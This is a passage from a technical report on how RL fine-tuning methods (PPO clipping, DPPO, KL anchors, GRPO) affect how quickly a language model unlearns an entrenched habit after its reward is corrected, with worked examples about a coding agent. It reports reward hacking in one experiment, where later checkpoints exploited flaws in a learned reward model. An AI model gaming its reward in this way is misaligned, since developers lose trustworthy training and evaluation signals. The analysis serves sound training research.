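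The paper then reports a search for the smallest restriction that would prevent the collapse. Blocking negative-advantage updates to tokens whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5 since sampling was enough, but a threshold of 0.8 was too loose. The updates blocked at the 0.5 threshold made up at most 0.5% of all updates. The paper suggests that harshly penalising a token to which the model assigns a high probability may damage the model's knowledge.

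That is awkward for anyone trying to train out a habit, since harshly penalising a likely action is also the fastest way to remove it. The four-round path in the table lowers the habit by at most about 0.2 per round, well below 0.5. But a policy can overshoot the clip, so that margin isn't guaranteed.

A second group of tests measured which tokens clipping affects. In a GRPO run with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, most clipped tokens had probabilities below about 0.15. In a similar run with a larger model, the frequently clipped tokens included numbers, mathematical symbols, and words such as "Wait", "Instead" and "However", which often introduce a change of course. Switching off clipping for tokens with a probability below 0.1 made learning substantially faster.

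Removing both the upper and lower limits worked best. Removing only the upper limit for unlikely tokens kept the policy's entropy high, meaning that its choices stayed varied, but did not significantly speed up learning. Removing only the lower limit made early learning much faster, until entropy collapsed and performance dropped.

This result fits poorly with the idea that the cap on rare alternatives is always the main limit on how fast a policy changes. Ordinary mathematics training is a different problem from unlearning one habit. Much of it may consist of suppressing unlikely mistakes, while retraining the coding agent requires making one unlikely good action more probable. Still, the result is a reason not to expect much from Clip-Higher alone.

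The larger experiments trained five configurations, built on Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters, on about 13,000 mathematics problems. They measured accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. DPPO learned faster than GRPO with Clip-Higher in all five configurations and ended with higher accuracy. GRPO with Clip-Higher collapsed in one configuration and CISPO in another. DPPO's results changed little for total variation thresholds between 0.10 and 0.20, or KL thresholds between 0.05 and 0.15.

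A further experiment trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with a learned reward model. After 150 steps, DPPO reached a reward of 51.3 and GRPO reached 36.7. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an outside test in which a judge compares responses, DPPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 80.9%, against 77.1% for GRPO. DPPO's reward rose to 70.3 by step 450, but its later checkpoints scored lower on AlpacaEval than the one from step 150. The paper attributes this to reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in the reward. A looser limit on rare tokens helps a policy follow its reward, whether or not the reward's flaws have been corrected.

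Yao and colleagues repeated the comparison in six settings, some of them with low-precision arithmetic, which increases the mismatch between the two engines. GRPO with Clip-Higher was generally unstable. Training with no trust region sometimes did very well, but performance dropped in three of the six settings, and in one of these accuracy fell from 0.25 to 0.17. DPPO was more stable, but often slower than DRPO, their proposed replacement. DRPO weakens a token's gradient as the token approaches DPPO's limit and reverses the gradient beyond it. For a habit, that reversal would remove the extra speed that overshooting can provide.

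Mao and colleagues criticise PPO and DPPO for using the same threshold at every position in a response. Changing an early token alters the context for everything after it, so their method, CPPO, allows less divergence at early tokens and tightens the limit further as a response drifts from the old policy. They report the best average AIME scores among the methods they compared. CPPO would probably slow the loss of a habit that begins near the start of a response and allow more change at later tokens.

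The three papers don't provide independent confirmation, because Xiangxin Zhou is an author of all of them and most of their experiments train Qwen models on mathematics. No experiment involves correcting a reward partway through training, so DPPO's advantage for unlearning a habit is an inference from its formula.

### Does clipping favour what is already likely?

PPO's upper limit lets a token's probability rise by at most ε times its old value. With ε = 0.2, a token at 0.8 can gain 16 percentage points in a round, while one at 0.01 can gain only 0.2. Researchers began disputing in 2025 whether this difference noticeably strengthens existing behaviour.

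Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, unrelated to whether its answers were right. Accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic reward checks. Shao and colleagues attributed the gain to clipping. In their account, the upper clipping limit favours likely tokens, so even a random reward strengthens what the model already tends to do, and this model tended to reason in a code-like style that works well on such problems.

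The results did not carry over well. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME. Another group suspected that the model had seen the benchmark before. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while Llama3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains. If the group is right, random rewards mostly brought out memorised answers.

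Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, tested whether clipping explains the accuracy gains from training on random rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards in several runs with clipping (ε = 0.2) and several without. Accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it, which is evidence against that explanation. Entropy fell steadily in the clipped runs and rose in the unclipped ones. The researchers conclude that clipping makes a policy more deterministic under random rewards but provides no useful learning signal.

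They also offer a theoretical argument, but it is much weaker evidence than the runs without clipping. With their training settings, the unclipped learning signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction that clipping makes to it. But this bound only compares absolute sizes. Under random rewards, the unclipped signal is positive as often as negative, so it tends to average out over many updates, while a small correction that always points the same way would accumulate.

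Chen and colleagues also argue that contamination is not the full explanation, since they found similar gains in a distilled Llama model. But they describe that model's base and teacher as contaminated on the same benchmark, which weakens the argument. They propose that strong models benefit because most of their responses are already correct, so random rewards do them less harm. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models.

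The most relevant result for a near-certain habit is Chen and colleagues' calculation that, in a two-option example, random rewards without clipping raise entropy on average when one option's probability is above about 0.82. Such rewards would slowly weaken a habit with probability 0.99. In their runs, clipping reversed the trend in overall entropy, so it may also help keep such a habit in place while the reward is uninformative. It is unclear how far this applies under a corrected reward, because a consistent signal could easily outweigh the effect.

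Clipping was active on at most 0.2% of tokens in these runs, and Chen and colleagues report that the rate for GRPO is usually below 1%. Clipping can still matter at these rates, because even 0.1% of a 4,096-token response is about four tokens, and in the DPPO experiments clipping mostly affected unlikely tokens. The one token that starts an edit instead of another test run could be clipped in every batch with little effect on the average rate.

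## How a KL penalty sets the pace and the end point of change

A KL penalty subtracts a fixed amount of reward for each nat of divergence. It sets no hard limit on movement, so the policy moves further when the move gains more reward. A step penalty, which penalizes divergence from the previous policy with coefficient λ, affects how long the habit lasts. The KL anchor, with coefficient β, can also keep the habit in place permanently, even when the corrected reward is right and training never stops.

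### A step penalty adds up past values

Suppose that in each round the optimiser finds the policy π that maximises

Σ_a π(a) · Q(a) − λ · Σ_a π(a) · ln( π(a) / π_old(a) )

for one situation. Q(a) is the worth of option a, and the second sum is the KL divergence from the new policy to the old one. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the maximum is where every option offers the same marginal gain:

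Q(a) − λ · ln( π(a) / π_old(a) ) = the same number for every a.

Solving for π(a) gives

π_new(a) ∝ π_old(a) · exp( Q(a) / λ ),

where ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. This update is a form of mirror descent, and *Stochastic MeanFlow Policies* (2026) gives the same formula. It is also the multiplicative rule that Shani and colleagues derived for the penalised version of TRPO.

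With two options the rescaling drops out. If Δ is the habit's value minus the alternative's, then

z_new = z_old + Δ/λ.

The log-odds are therefore the sum of all past value differences, divided by λ. Suppose the coding agent starts at even odds, and for 50 rounds re-running the tests is worth 0.2 more than editing straight away. With λ = 1, the log-odds of re-running the tests rise to 10, which is a probability of 99.995%. If a corrected reward then makes re-running worth 0.2 less than editing, the agent needs another 50 rounds to return to even odds. A larger λ would slow the learning and the unlearning equally, so the return would still take 50 rounds.

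After 100 rounds of the old reward, the habit's probability would be 99.9999998%. Nobody could tell that from 99.995% by watching the agent, but a habit at the higher probability takes twice as long to undo.

With a KL penalty, the size of the correction affects how fast the policy changes, which it largely doesn't in TRPO. If a re-run becomes worth 1 less instead of 0.2 less, the change takes 10 rounds instead of 50.

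*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves a bound for this exact update. After t rounds, the expected reward falls short of the best possible by at most λ · ln(1/p₀)/t, where p₀ is the probability of a best response at the start (averaged over prompts, if there are several). For a correction, the start is the moment the reward changes. If the alternative that is now best has a probability of 0.01 at that point, the bound is 4.6λ/t. If its probability is 0.0001, the bound is 9.2λ/t, so making the alternative a hundred times rarer doubles the number of rounds needed to guarantee a given shortfall. An option with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero because the update multiplies existing probabilities.

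One version of PPO replaces clipping with a KL penalty. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that maximising this penalised objective amounts to one mirror descent step when the KL term is measured from the new policy to the old. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, point out that PPO's standard penalty is measured from the old policy to the new.

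The direction of the KL divergence hardly matters for small steps. With λ = 1 and an alternative that is better by 0.2, one round raises a probability of 0.01 to 0.0122 under the closed form above and to 0.0125 under PPO's standard penalty. If the alternative is better by 1, the probability rises to 0.027 under the closed form and to 0.10 under the standard penalty. Large corrections can therefore take effect sooner under the standard penalty than the running sum implies.

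### Averaging protects against errors and delays corrections

*Leverage the Average* (Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues, 2020) studies approximate value iteration, which repeatedly re-estimates each action's value from its reward and the estimated value of what follows. Adding a KL penalty towards the previous policy makes the method implicitly average its value estimates across rounds. The analysis builds on the fact that a sum over k rounds is k times an average.

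An overestimate in one round can then cancel an underestimate in another. Vieillard and colleagues prove a bound whose error term depends on an average of the estimation errors, whereas in earlier bounds the errors accumulate. Their bound also grows in proportion to the horizon (roughly the number of future steps that count) rather than to its square. With γ = 0.99, the horizon is about 100 steps, so the factor is about 100 instead of 10,000.

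A KL penalty protects against estimation errors, but it also slows guaranteed convergence, even when every estimate is perfect. One NeurIPS reviewer of *Leverage the Average* (2020) notes that the error-free part of the bound shrinks as 1/k with the penalty and as γ^k without it, which is eventually much faster. Another reviewer adds that the averaged error vanishes if the errors have no predictable direction.

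A critic that lags behind a corrected reward errs predictably toward the old reward. Suppose its estimates for later situations keep Δ at +0.2 for five rounds after the correction. The sum grows for those five rounds, and undoing that growth takes another five, so the lag adds ten rounds in total.

Averaging reduces noise by giving weight to old values, and that same weight slows the policy's response to a revaluation. After 50 rounds at +0.2 and ten at −0.2, the average gap is still +0.13, so the policy still favours the habit. The 50 old values were accurate when the algorithm computed them, but they still count towards the average after the change. The theorem assumes that the reward stays fixed, so applying it to changed rewards is an inference.

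Vieillard and colleagues also tested neural networks, where some of the theorem's assumptions fail. The penalty still helped, and its best strength depended on the problem. One reviewer thought the range of tasks was limited. Another wanted a variant that computed the penalised policy exactly, to separate errors in the values from errors in the policy step. Neither the theory nor these experiments show how quickly behaviour follows a reward that changes partway through training.

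### An anchor alone fixes the end point

Now remove the step penalty and keep only the anchor. The derivation is the same with the reference model in place of the old policy, and Brown and colleagues write it out in full. For a single choice with reward r(a), the best policy is

π*(a) ∝ π_ref(a) · exp( r(a) / β ),

which in log-odds means z* = z_ref + Δ/β, where z_ref is the habit's log-odds in the reference model.

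This formula depends on the current reward and the reference model, but not on how long the old reward lasted or how strong the habit became. With β = 0.05 and a reference at even odds, a reward gap of +0.2 puts the best policy at z = 4, where the habit has a probability of 98.2%. Correcting the gap to −0.2 moves the best policy to z = −4, where the probability is 1.8%.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) report in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* that nearly all practical work on reinforcement learning from human feedback uses the KL-regularized objective. Their algorithm's total shortfall, or regret, grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, whereas an earlier analysis gave growth with the square root.

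But that shortfall measures distance from the best anchored policy. If a harmful habit remains at 88% in the anchored optimum, a policy at 88% has no shortfall, so training can converge quickly by this measure without ever removing the habit.

### Both penalties together

With a step penalty and an anchor in the same objective, the condition at the maximum contains both logarithms, and solving it gives

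z_new = α · z_old + (1 − α) · z_ref + Δ/(λ + β), where α = λ/(λ + β).

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) gives the same solution as a product of a power of the reference model, a power of the old policy and an exponential of the value.

The policy settles where z_new equals z_old, which is at z_ref + Δ/β, the same end point as with the anchor alone. The coefficient λ does not appear in this expression, so the step penalty affects only the pace. Each round covers a fraction 1 − α of the remaining distance. *An analysis of Mirror-Descent Soft Actor-Critic* (2026) describes a similar update, with an entropy bonus in place of the anchor, as a geometric interpolation between the old policy and the full update.

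The anchor also reduces the influence of older gaps on the policy. Repeated substitution shows that z − z_ref approaches 1/β times a weighted average of past gaps, rather than a running sum. The latest gap has weight 1 − α, and each earlier one has α times the weight of the one after it. With λ = 0.95 and β = 0.05, α is 0.95, and a gap from 14 rounds ago has about half the weight of the latest.

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* arrives at the same average by starting from value learning. Brown and colleagues prove that a method that only learns values, moving each estimate part of the way towards a new one, produces the same policies as an objective with both penalties. In their formula, moving 5% of the way each round with an anchor of 0.05 corresponds to a step penalty of 0.95. Their experiments always moved the estimates the full distance, so they don't test the step penalty.

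The coding agent with λ = 0.95 and β = 0.05 has a reference model at even odds (z_ref = 0), and training with a gap of +0.2 took the agent to z = 4. Someone then corrects the gap to −0.2. The table compares this agent with an identical one whose anchor the engineers remove at the same moment. The last column covers a habit the reference model already had.

| Rounds after the correction | Acquired habit, with anchor | Acquired habit, anchor removed | Habit already in the reference (z_ref = 6), with anchor |
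|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 98% | 99.995% |
| 14 | 48% | 74% | 99.7% |
| 19 | 27% | 50% | 99.3% |
| 40 | 5% | 1% | 95% |
| 100 | 2% | below 0.001% | 89% |
| End point | 1.8% | 0% | 88% |

The anchored agent's probability of choosing the habit falls below one half in round 14, while the unanchored agent takes 19 rounds to reach one half. In the first round, the anchored agent's log-odds of choosing the habit fall by 0.4, half from the corrected value and half from the pull towards the reference policy. The unanchored agent's log-odds fall by 0.21. The pull weakens as the policy approaches the reference and opposes the correction once the policy has passed it, so from about round 30 the unanchored agent is less likely to choose the habit than the anchored one.

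Starting both agents at z = 4 understates the effect of forgetting. An agent originally trained without the anchor for 500 rounds at +0.2 would need another 500 rounds to undo the habit. The anchor keeps the habit from growing beyond z = 4 however long the old reward lasts, so undoing it still takes 14 rounds.

Reducing λ to 0.45 cuts the 14 rounds to seven, and removing the step penalty cuts them to one. The end point stays at 1.8% in both cases. Reducing β lengthens the memory, which is about (λ + β)/β rounds. At λ = 0.95, that is 20 rounds for β = 0.05 and about 950 for β = 0.001. With the smaller β, the anchor does little to erase old values within a run of a few hundred rounds.

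Forgetting matters most when a correction removes the reward for a habit without penalising it. The gap is then zero, so without an anchor nothing is added to the running sum and the probability of a re-run stays at 98% indefinitely. The anchor gradually pulls that probability back towards the reference model's 50%, and it reaches 60% after 45 rounds.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026), a study of training on noisy rewards, derives a continuous-time version of this drift. In its model, the KL term pulls the log-odds back toward the reference at a rate of β times their distance from it. With β = 0.05, this pull halves the distance in 13.9 units of time, close to the 13.5 rounds that the recursion gives here.

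The pace depends slightly on implementation. In Brown and colleagues' description of PPO for language models, the algorithm subtracts the anchor penalty from the reward when it processes the batch, so the pull depends on the old policy's distance from the reference, not the new one's. In the recursion, λ then replaces λ + β, which reduces the 14 rounds to 13 and leaves the end point unchanged.

### When the reference model already has the habit

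In the first two columns, training built the habit, and the reference model didn't share it. Suppose instead that the reference model had learned to re-run tests from example transcripts, and did so 99.75% of the time (z_ref = 6). The old reward pushed the habit up to z = 10. The corrected reward brings it down to 6 − 4 = 2, a probability of 88%, and it stays there.

Once the agent reaches 88%, further change would raise the KL penalty by more than it raises the expected reward. Moving to even odds would add 0.076 to the expected reward, since the agent would avoid losing 0.2 in another 38% of cases, but it would add 0.098 to the KL penalty. Loosening the step penalty only gets the agent to 88% sooner.

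More training doesn't help either. The habit's probability falls after the correction and then levels off, which is easy to mistake for the effect of a penalty on re-runs that is too noisy to learn from. Raising PPO's ε or lowering λ in response adjusts a limit on how fast the policy changes, but the obstacle is the end point set by the KL penalty.

Research on games has found the same separation between pace and end point. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes magnetic mirror descent, which penalises distance from both the previous policy and a fixed "magnet" policy. With a uniform magnet, the method converges exponentially fast in simple two-player games, but to a compromise. *NashDreamer* (2026) explains that while the fixed magnet has any weight, the method stays a finite distance from a Nash equilibrium, the point at which neither player can gain by changing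 strategy. *NashDreamer* controls the step size with PPO-style clipping, but this doesn't remove the offset, which the magnet causes.

One reason to accept such an offset is that the anchor hedges against a wrong reward, and a corrected reward could be wrong too. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) proves that maximising reward minus a KL penalty is equivalent to maximising reward against an imagined opponent who can alter the rewards within a limited set. For any altered reward in that set, the policy earns at least the value of its penalised objective.

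The KL penalty protects unevenly against errors in the reward, though. For a single choice, their formulas imply that the opponent can lower one option's reward by at most β · ln(1/π_ref(a)), which in the example is 0.30 for editing straight away and about 0.0001 for re-running. The penalty therefore gives substantial protection when the reward overrates something the reference model rarely does, as often happens in reward hacking, but almost none when it overrates something the reference model nearly always does. For a habit inherited from the reference model, the error is usually of the second kind.

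With a reference model that rarely re-ran the tests (z_ref = −3), the old reward would have brought the habit to z = 1, a probability of 73%, and the corrected reward takes it below 50% in three rounds. Resetting the reference after training has built a habit puts that habit into the reference model, so the last column of the table then applies.

### How large a correction has to be

The end point gives a simple test. Write the gap as the amount by which the alternative is now better. The habit eventually loses its majority only if

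gap > β · z_ref.

If the reference model followed the habit 99.99% of the time, z_ref is ln 9,999, or 9.21. For illustrative β values of 0.04 and 0.001, the gap has to exceed 0.37 and 0.009 respectively to bring the habit below 50%. Bringing it below 1% requires a larger gap, because the log-odds have to fall below −4.6.

| Habit in the reference | β = 0.04: lose majority | β = 0.04: fall below 1% | β = 0.001: lose majority | β = 0.001: fall below 1% |
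|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| 99% | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.005 | 0.009 |
| 99.99% | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.009 | 0.014 |

Suppose a completed coding task earns 1, and the corrected reward deducts 0.05 for a pointless re-run. At β = 0.001, that deduction is more than enough for every row of the table. At β = 0.04, it is too small even for a habit the reference model shows 90% of the time, which would settle at about 72%. The engineer could raise the deduction, lower β or change the reference model, each of which changes a term in the same inequality.

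Only the ratio of the reward gap to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A threshold copied from another project is therefore of little use unless both projects' rewards have the same scale, and GRPO's reward normalisation changes that scale during training.

For a habit that takes several tokens, z_ref has to cover the whole behaviour. Brown and colleagues note that, without discounting, the KL divergence between complete responses equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token. If editing straight away takes two tokens that each have a probability of 0.01 in the reference model, its total probability is 0.0001. Checking only the first token would give a threshold of 0.18 at β = 0.04, instead of the correct 0.37.

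A habit, such as re-running the tests, can also take several forms. *Rate or Fate?* splits the KL divergence exactly into a part between the good and bad groups of responses and parts within each group. If every way of re-running the tests loses the same reward, the anchored optimum leaves the proportions among them unchanged, and the two-option formula applies to their total probability.

A correction that misses a variant of the behavior it penalizes does much less. Suppose the reference model runs the full suite 90% of the time, runs it in two halves 9.75% of the time, and edits straight away in the remaining 0.25%. With β = 0.05, a deduction of 0.2 that applies only to full runs makes the policy run the suite in two halves 84% of the time and edit straight away only about 2% of the time.

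### Exact values, separate situations and full optimisation

The formulas assume that each option's value is known exactly. A real run estimates the difference in value from samples, and some batches contain no samples of the alternative. The KL penalty can still pull the policy towards the reference in those rounds, so a habit from the reference policy may regain some of the probability it had lost.

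In tasks with several steps, an action's value also has to include later penalties. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* uses values that subtract the penalty for diverging from the reference model at later turns. If editing straight away leads to situations where the agent must also behave unlike the reference model, these penalties reduce that choice's advantage over the habit. The correction then has to be larger than the single-choice threshold suggests.

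The closed forms treat the policy as a table with a separate entry for each situation, but a neural network doesn't work that way, and real runs are less tidy. Brown and colleagues trained billion-parameter models to summarise posts and hold dialogues, and varied the anchor coefficient. The final reward didn't rise steadily with the final distance from the reference, which they attribute to noise in training.

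Finally, each round is supposed to find the exact maximum. PPO takes a limited number of gradient steps instead. With an anchor, the plain gradient's expected push on z becomes

p(1 − p) · ( Δ − β · (z − z_ref) ),

where p is the habit's probability. The bracket is zero at z_ref + Δ/β, so the end point is the same as before. The pace is not. At 99.995%, p(1 − p) is about 5,500 times smaller than at even odds, and it shrinks the correction and the anchor's pull alike. A reference habit in a real run may therefore stay near 99.995% for a long time, well above the 88% at which the anchor would hold it. The end point is the more dependable prediction, and the round counts are better for comparing settings than for scheduling a run.

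## How GRPO, which has no critic, keeps or drops a habit

GRPO has no critic, so no outdated value estimate can delay its response to a corrected reward. But it scores each response only against other responses to the same prompt, so the scores reflect how a habit affects the reward only when some of those responses lack the habit. Most groups contain no such response when the policy shows the habit almost every time.

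### The advantage, the loss and the penalty

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a cheaper relative of PPO. For each prompt, the old policy samples G responses, and a reward R scores each one. The advantage of response i is

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

and every token in the response gets this same number. The optimiser then maximises the average, over responses and their tokens, of

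min( r · A_i, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i ) − β · k.

GRPO's loss combines PPO's clipped objective, including its tight cap on unlikely tokens, with a KL anchor to a reference model. The KL term is estimated from the sampled token alone as k = x − ln x − 1, where x is the reference model's probability for that token divided by the current policy's. The estimate is zero when the two models give the token the same probability and positive otherwise. Lambert notes that PPO traditionally subtracts the penalty from the reward, whereas standard GRPO puts it directly into the loss.

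Versions of GRPO differ in which model they penalise the policy for diverging from. The algorithm in *DeepSeekMath* replaces the reference model with the current policy at the start of each outer iteration. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) penalises divergence from the policy that collected the batch, so its penalty (β = 0.04) limits the size of each step rather than the total distance from a fixed model. In the paper's experiments with sparse rewards, GRPO collapsed without this penalty, and the error rose during training.

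### A corrected reward needs a mixed group

GRPO computes new advantages for every batch, so a corrected reward takes full effect in the next batch, but only in groups whose rewards differ. Suppose the coding agent now loses one unit of reward for re-running its tests, and all 16 responses in a group re-run them. Every reward is −1 and so is the mean, so every advantage is zero. A deduction of 100 would give the same result. GRPO also lacks the accidental help that PPO can get in such a batch from an out-of-date critic, which still predicts the old, higher reward and so makes the advantages negative.

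The table gives the share of groups that contain the alternative at least once, assuming one such choice per response.

| Probability of the alternative | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.001 | 0.80% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 0.0001 | 0.08% | 0.16% | 0.64% |

With 64 prompts per batch and 16 responses per prompt, an alternative with probability 0.01 appears in nine or ten groups. One with probability 0.0001 appears in only about one batch in ten. Larger groups hardly change this for a very rare alternative if the total number of responses stays the same, because increasing the group size to 64 reduces the number of prompts to 16.

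Some training recipes discard groups considered uninformative, which can remove useful evidence about a habit. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) describes a version of DAPO that keeps a group only if it contains at least one correct and one incorrect answer. Suppose all 16 responses in a group solve the task and one skips the re-run. Their rewards differ only because of the deduction, so the group gives the clearest evidence of how the habit affects reward, but this filter discards it. An engineer who has added a deduction can keep such groups by filtering on differences in the full reward instead of correctness.

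### How strongly a lone response counts

When rewards take only two values, the advantages depend only on how many responses got each one. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, write the advantage of a correct response as the square root of the number wrong divided by the number right. A lone success among 16 gets √15, or about 3.87, while a success in an evenly split group gets 1. (A standard deviation computed with G − 1 instead of G makes the first figure 3.75. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect how informative the estimate is.)

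If all 16 responses succeed and only one skips the re-run, that response gets an advantage of 3.87 and the others get −0.26 each. The size of the deduction cancels out, so a deduction of 0.05 has the same effect as one of 5. For the two-option agent, the expected push on z away from the habit is about 0.037 when the habit's probability is 0.99, compared with 0.0099 for a plain gradient and a one-unit gap. At 0.9999, the figures are about 0.00039 and 0.0001. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the push nearly four times as strong, but the push still shrinks about a hundredfold when the alternative becomes a hundred times rarer.

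When task success also varies, it affects the advantages far more than the re-run penalty does. Suppose a success earns a reward of 1, a re-run carries a penalty of 0.05, and half the group succeeds. A response that succeeds without the re-run gets an advantage of about 1.09, and one that succeeds with it gets 0.99. If the lone response without a re-run happens to fail, it gets −0.91. The penalty makes a difference of only 0.1 in advantage, which the policy can learn from only by averaging over many groups. In any single update, whether skipping the re-run becomes more or less likely depends on whether that lone response happens to succeed. If it fails by chance while all the others succeed, its advantage is nearly −3.9.

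The same scaling also enlarges meaningless differences. If 16 rewards differ only by noise in the third decimal place, their advantages are as large as they would be if the noise were a thousand times bigger. For this reason, Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026) rounded their classifier's scores to two decimals in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*.

Wang and colleagues object to GRPO's large weight on rare successes because some are guesses. With four answer options, blind guessing gets about four of 16 responses right, yet a lone correct response still receives an advantage of 3.87. Their replacement, SignBalance, gives every correct response the same advantage, however rare, and scales the advantages of the wrong responses so that the group's total is still zero. On eight mathematics benchmarks, a model with half a billion parameters averaged 36.6% with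 SignBalance, 36.3% with DAPO and 34.2% with GRPO. Most of the gain over GRPO came from tests with a small set of possible answers, and SignBalance scored three points lower than GRPO on MATH-500, an open-answer test.

The large weight mostly helps someone who is removing a habit. The formula doesn't distinguish a rare response without the habit from a lucky guess, so SignBalance would shrink that response's advantage relative to the others in the batch. This would probably slow the loss of a near-certain habit, though Wang and colleagues didn't test it.

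### Useless steps share the credit

Because all tokens in a response share one advantage, a pointless re-run in a successful response gets the same credit as the edit that solved the task. Wang and colleagues describe this in search agents rewarded only for the final answer. Two correct responses get equal advantages, even if one made several redundant searches.

A useless step still need not grow steadily. A group's advantages sum to zero, so if all 16 responses contain the re-run at the same point, the positive advantages of the successes and the negative advantages of the failures cancel there on the first gradient step. If only some responses contain it and it has no effect on success, the updates to it cancel on average over many groups. The habit then drifts with the noise unless the anchor pulls it away, as in the earlier case of a correction that removes a reward without adding a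 penalty.

Response length also affects how much each token counts. *DeepSeekMath*'s version averages over the tokens of each response before averaging over responses, so a token in a 1,000-token response weighs twice as much as one in a 2,000-token response. If skipping the re-run halves a response's length, each of its tokens counts twice as much, whether the response succeeds or fails. According to *PrAg-PO* (2026), most reinforcement learning libraries instead average over all tokens together, which removes this difference.

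### The standard deviation also rescales the anchor

GRPO divides the rewards by the group's standard deviation, σ, but does not rescale the KL penalty. If σ stays roughly constant, maximising R/σ − β · KL selects the same policy as maximising R − βσ · KL, so the penalty's strength in units of the original reward is βσ. Nobody seems to have measured how this affects a habit.

With β = 0.04 and half the responses succeeding, the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, is about 0.5 and the effective KL coefficient, βσ, is 0.02. If all 16 responses succeed and only one avoids a deduction of 0.05, σ is about 0.012 and the effective coefficient is about 0.0005. The effective strength of the KL penalty can therefore differ by a factor of 40 at the same β, depending on how hard the prompts are.

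The earlier threshold at which a habit loses its majority, β · z_ref, changes by the same factor. For a habit that the reference model follows 99.99% of the time, the threshold would be 0.18 on the harder prompts and below 0.005 on the easy ones. A deduction of 0.05 would therefore end the habit's majority on the easy prompts but not on the harder ones. This makes prompts that the agent nearly always solves better for training out the habit, provided that some responses leave it out. If all rewards in a group are equal, σ is zero and only the anchor affects the policy.

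### The KL estimate is off

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, found an error in GRPO's penalty. The penalty is supposed to measure the current policy's divergence from the reference model, but the old policy samples the tokens. To account for this, the average should weight each token's penalty k by the probability ratio r. GRPO leaves that weight out, which biases the gradient. They propose replacing k with r · k.

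On the first gradient step after sampling, every ratio is 1, so the omission looks harmless. It isn't, because the optimiser differentiates the penalty, and the missing weight has a derivative of its own. Working through that first step shows that the uncorrected term has the gradient of the KL divergence taken in the other direction, from the reference model to the policy. For a two-way choice, the pull of the penalty on z is

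- β · (p − p_ref) without the weight, and
- β · p(1 − p) · (z − z_ref) with it,

where p is the habit's probability and p_ref is its probability in the reference model. The two versions have different end points. The table gives the gap in reward needed to push a habit below a given level, in multiples of the effective coefficient (βσ), for training that takes one gradient step per batch.

| Habit in the reference | As published: lose majority | Corrected: lose majority | As published: fall below 1% | Corrected: fall below 1% |
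|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.6 | 2.2 | 90 | 6.8 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 4.6 | 99 | 9.2 |
| 99.99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 100 | 13.8 |

The published penalty thus makes it easier than the corrected one does to bring a near-certain habit below half of cases, but much harder to remove the last few per cent. Suppose the reference model re-runs its tests 99% of the time and the policy now does so only 1% of the time. When the agent does re-run them, x, the ratio of the first probability to the second, is 99. The published term then raises the habit's probability with a weight of 98, compared with about 4.6 for the corrected term.

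With β = 0.04, a deduction of 0.05 and σ = 0.5, a habit at 99% in the reference model would settle at about 39% under the published penalty and 89% under the corrected one. An engineer who applies the correction partway through a run could therefore see an old habit return even if the reward has no fault. These end points assume exact averages. A real run will be noisier because it depends on rare samples with large weights.

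Zhang and colleagues report scores up to six points higher than DAPO's on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. Their method also changes the clipping and periodically updates the reference model, so the corrected penalty alone may not account for the gain.

### Does the anchor spare short decisions?

A habit such as re-running the tests starts with a short decision, and one recent theory implies that a KL penalty barely restrains such decisions. In *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide a response into decisions to stop or try again and stretches of content, each containing some reasoning and a candidate answer. A stretch of several hundred tokens adds several hundred terms to the KL penalty, while a decision adds only one. They conclude that the penalty keeps content close to the reference model but leaves decisions nearly unconstrained, which would help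 to explain how reinforcement learning teaches models to correct themselves.

Zhao and colleagues' analysis subtracts the KL penalty from the reward and attributes this arrangement to GRPO, but *DeepSeekMath* puts the penalty in the loss. A penalty in the reward is part of the outcome that earlier tokens get credit for, so in Zhao and colleagues' equations, a decision's value includes the penalties on everything written after it. If skipping the re-run leads the agent to write code unlike the reference model's, the decision to skip is penalized for that code too. When the penalty is in the loss, each token's penalty directly affects only that token's probabilities. Published GRPO therefore does keep later penalties from directly affecting a decision, but for a different reason from the one the theory gives.

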